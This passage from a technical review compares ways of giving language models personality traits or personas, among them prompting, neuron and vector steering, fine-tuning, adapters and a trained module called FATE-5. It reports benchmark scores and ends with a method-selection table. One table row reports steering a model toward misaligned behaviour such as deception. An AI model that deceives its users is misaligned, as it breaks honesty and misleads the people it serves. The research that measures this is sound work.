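Changing neurons did at least as well as either prompt on every model. On Llama, it tied with the description prompt, but its ratings varied less (a variance of 0.49 against 0.83). Also on Llama, supervised fine-tuning scored 9.61, and an older steering method that adds a vector at one layer scored 8.20. Human judges saw smaller differences, with average ranks (lower is better) of 2.27 for changing neurons, 2.32 for description prompts and 2.37 for fine-tuning.

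Stronger steering made the model more agreeable or disagreeable but less fluent, so Deng and colleagues chose the strongest setting that kept fluency close to that of prompting. They also argue that steering neurons combines traits better than prompting does. In their example, a model is asked to be both extraverted and neurotic, and they say the prompted reply shows only extraversion. Readers may well disagree, because that reply includes the stage direction "hyperventilates".

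Steering works less well for whole characters. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested steering on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, and combined them with 20 questions. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations for the two groups of prompts. GPT-4.1 then rated how well the replies showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

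| Behaviour | Prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five traits | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Persona types, such as a pirate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

According to Bas and Novak, a steering vector can strengthen a trait because a trait is a manner of speaking, but playing Marie Curie requires facts about her life. Naming her in a prompt leads the model to retrieve those facts, while adding a vector at one layer apparently doesn't.

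Steering and prompting nearly tied on trait expression, but steering made responses much less coherent and relevant. Across all behaviours, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompts, while relevance to the question averaged 44.0 and about 80. These averages include every trial, so settings that were too strong may have lowered them. Even so, steering's 2.9-point gain in trait expression is hard to justify if the model often stops answering the question. Developers also can't easily predict which vectors will work, because the measured separation between the two groups of examples had almost no correlation with success (r = −0.05).

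### A trained module for exact profiles

*FATE-5* (October 2026) compares all these approaches on the same task and tries to combine their strengths. It trains a small network to convert five trait scores into 64 "soft prompt" tokens, which are vectors placed before the text like a prompt but don't correspond to any words. The network learns from dialogues and from questionnaire answers that fit the requested scores. The researchers then train an adapter with DPO on pairs of replies, ranked by naturalness minus the error in the personality expressed.

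Two agents with different random profiles held a ten-turn conversation. Human raters judged which agent had more of a given trait, where guessing would be right half the time, and rated how natural the dialogue was.

| Method on Llama 3 8B | Correct trait judgements | Naturalness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with trait scores | 73.3% | 74.4 |
| Steering vectors | 78.5% | 20.2 |
| PsychAdapter (trained vectors) | 71.2% | 53.6 |
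| DPG (generated adapters) | 69.9% | 66.2 |
| FATE-5 | 78.7% | 67.8 |

The prompt produced the most natural dialogues. Its trait score was 5.4 points lower than FATE-5's, but this difference may be due to chance. If the study's 984 ratings were spread evenly over the five methods, the difference has a z of about 1.2, well below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Steering made traits about as recognisable as FATE-5 did, but its dialogues were so unnatural that few products could use them.

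The gap was larger when language models were the judges, with FATE-5 scoring 75.3% and the prompt 63.7%. Part of this gap comes from the prompt's wording. In a separate experiment on the same model, another prompt with numerical scores reached 69.0%, closing nearly half the gap, and its dialogues were rated slightly more natural than FATE-5's. But on OLMo 2 13B, the original prompt scored 51.3%, no better than guessing, while FATE-5 scored 72.7%.

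FATE-5's clearest success is calibration. On two questionnaires that weren't in its training data, its scores were off from the requested ones by 8.9 to 12.4 points out of 100, depending on the model. Prompting was off by 18.0 to 25.4 points, and steering by 26.8 to 28.8. Always scoring 50 would be off by about 28.9. FATE-5 had an advantage here because it was the only trained method whose training included questionnaires. That training also mattered for its dialogues, since the judges identified the right agent only 51.3% of the time when FATE-5 was trained without questionnaires.

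### Which method suits which constraint

The choice of method depends first on access. A developer without access to the weights or a fine-tuning service can only prompt. With an open model, the choice depends on what the prompt fails to do.

| Constraint | Method to try | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, or characters that change often | Prompt | Different wordings and long conversations |
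| A famous person or an occupation | Prompt | Facts as well as manner |
| One real speaker, with many transcripts available | Adapter | Consent, and drift compared with a good prompt |
| An anxious or careless character that must still solve problems | Supervised fine-tuning | Accuracy on the product's own tasks |
| Exact levels of five traits | Trained module such as FATE-5 | Behaviour, since questionnaires shaped the training |
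| One trait on a small open model, without training | Changing neurons | Fluency and relevance |

Drift alone is a poor reason to start training, because the meeting simulations gave mixed results on it and repeating the persona every few turns takes far less work than preparing a dataset. A trait that is slightly too weak is also a poor reason, since rewording the prompt may be enough. A developer with an open model should therefore first test several prompts and keep the best one as the baseline. Training or steering is worthwhile only if it beats that prompt on the product's own tasks by enough to justify the extra work.
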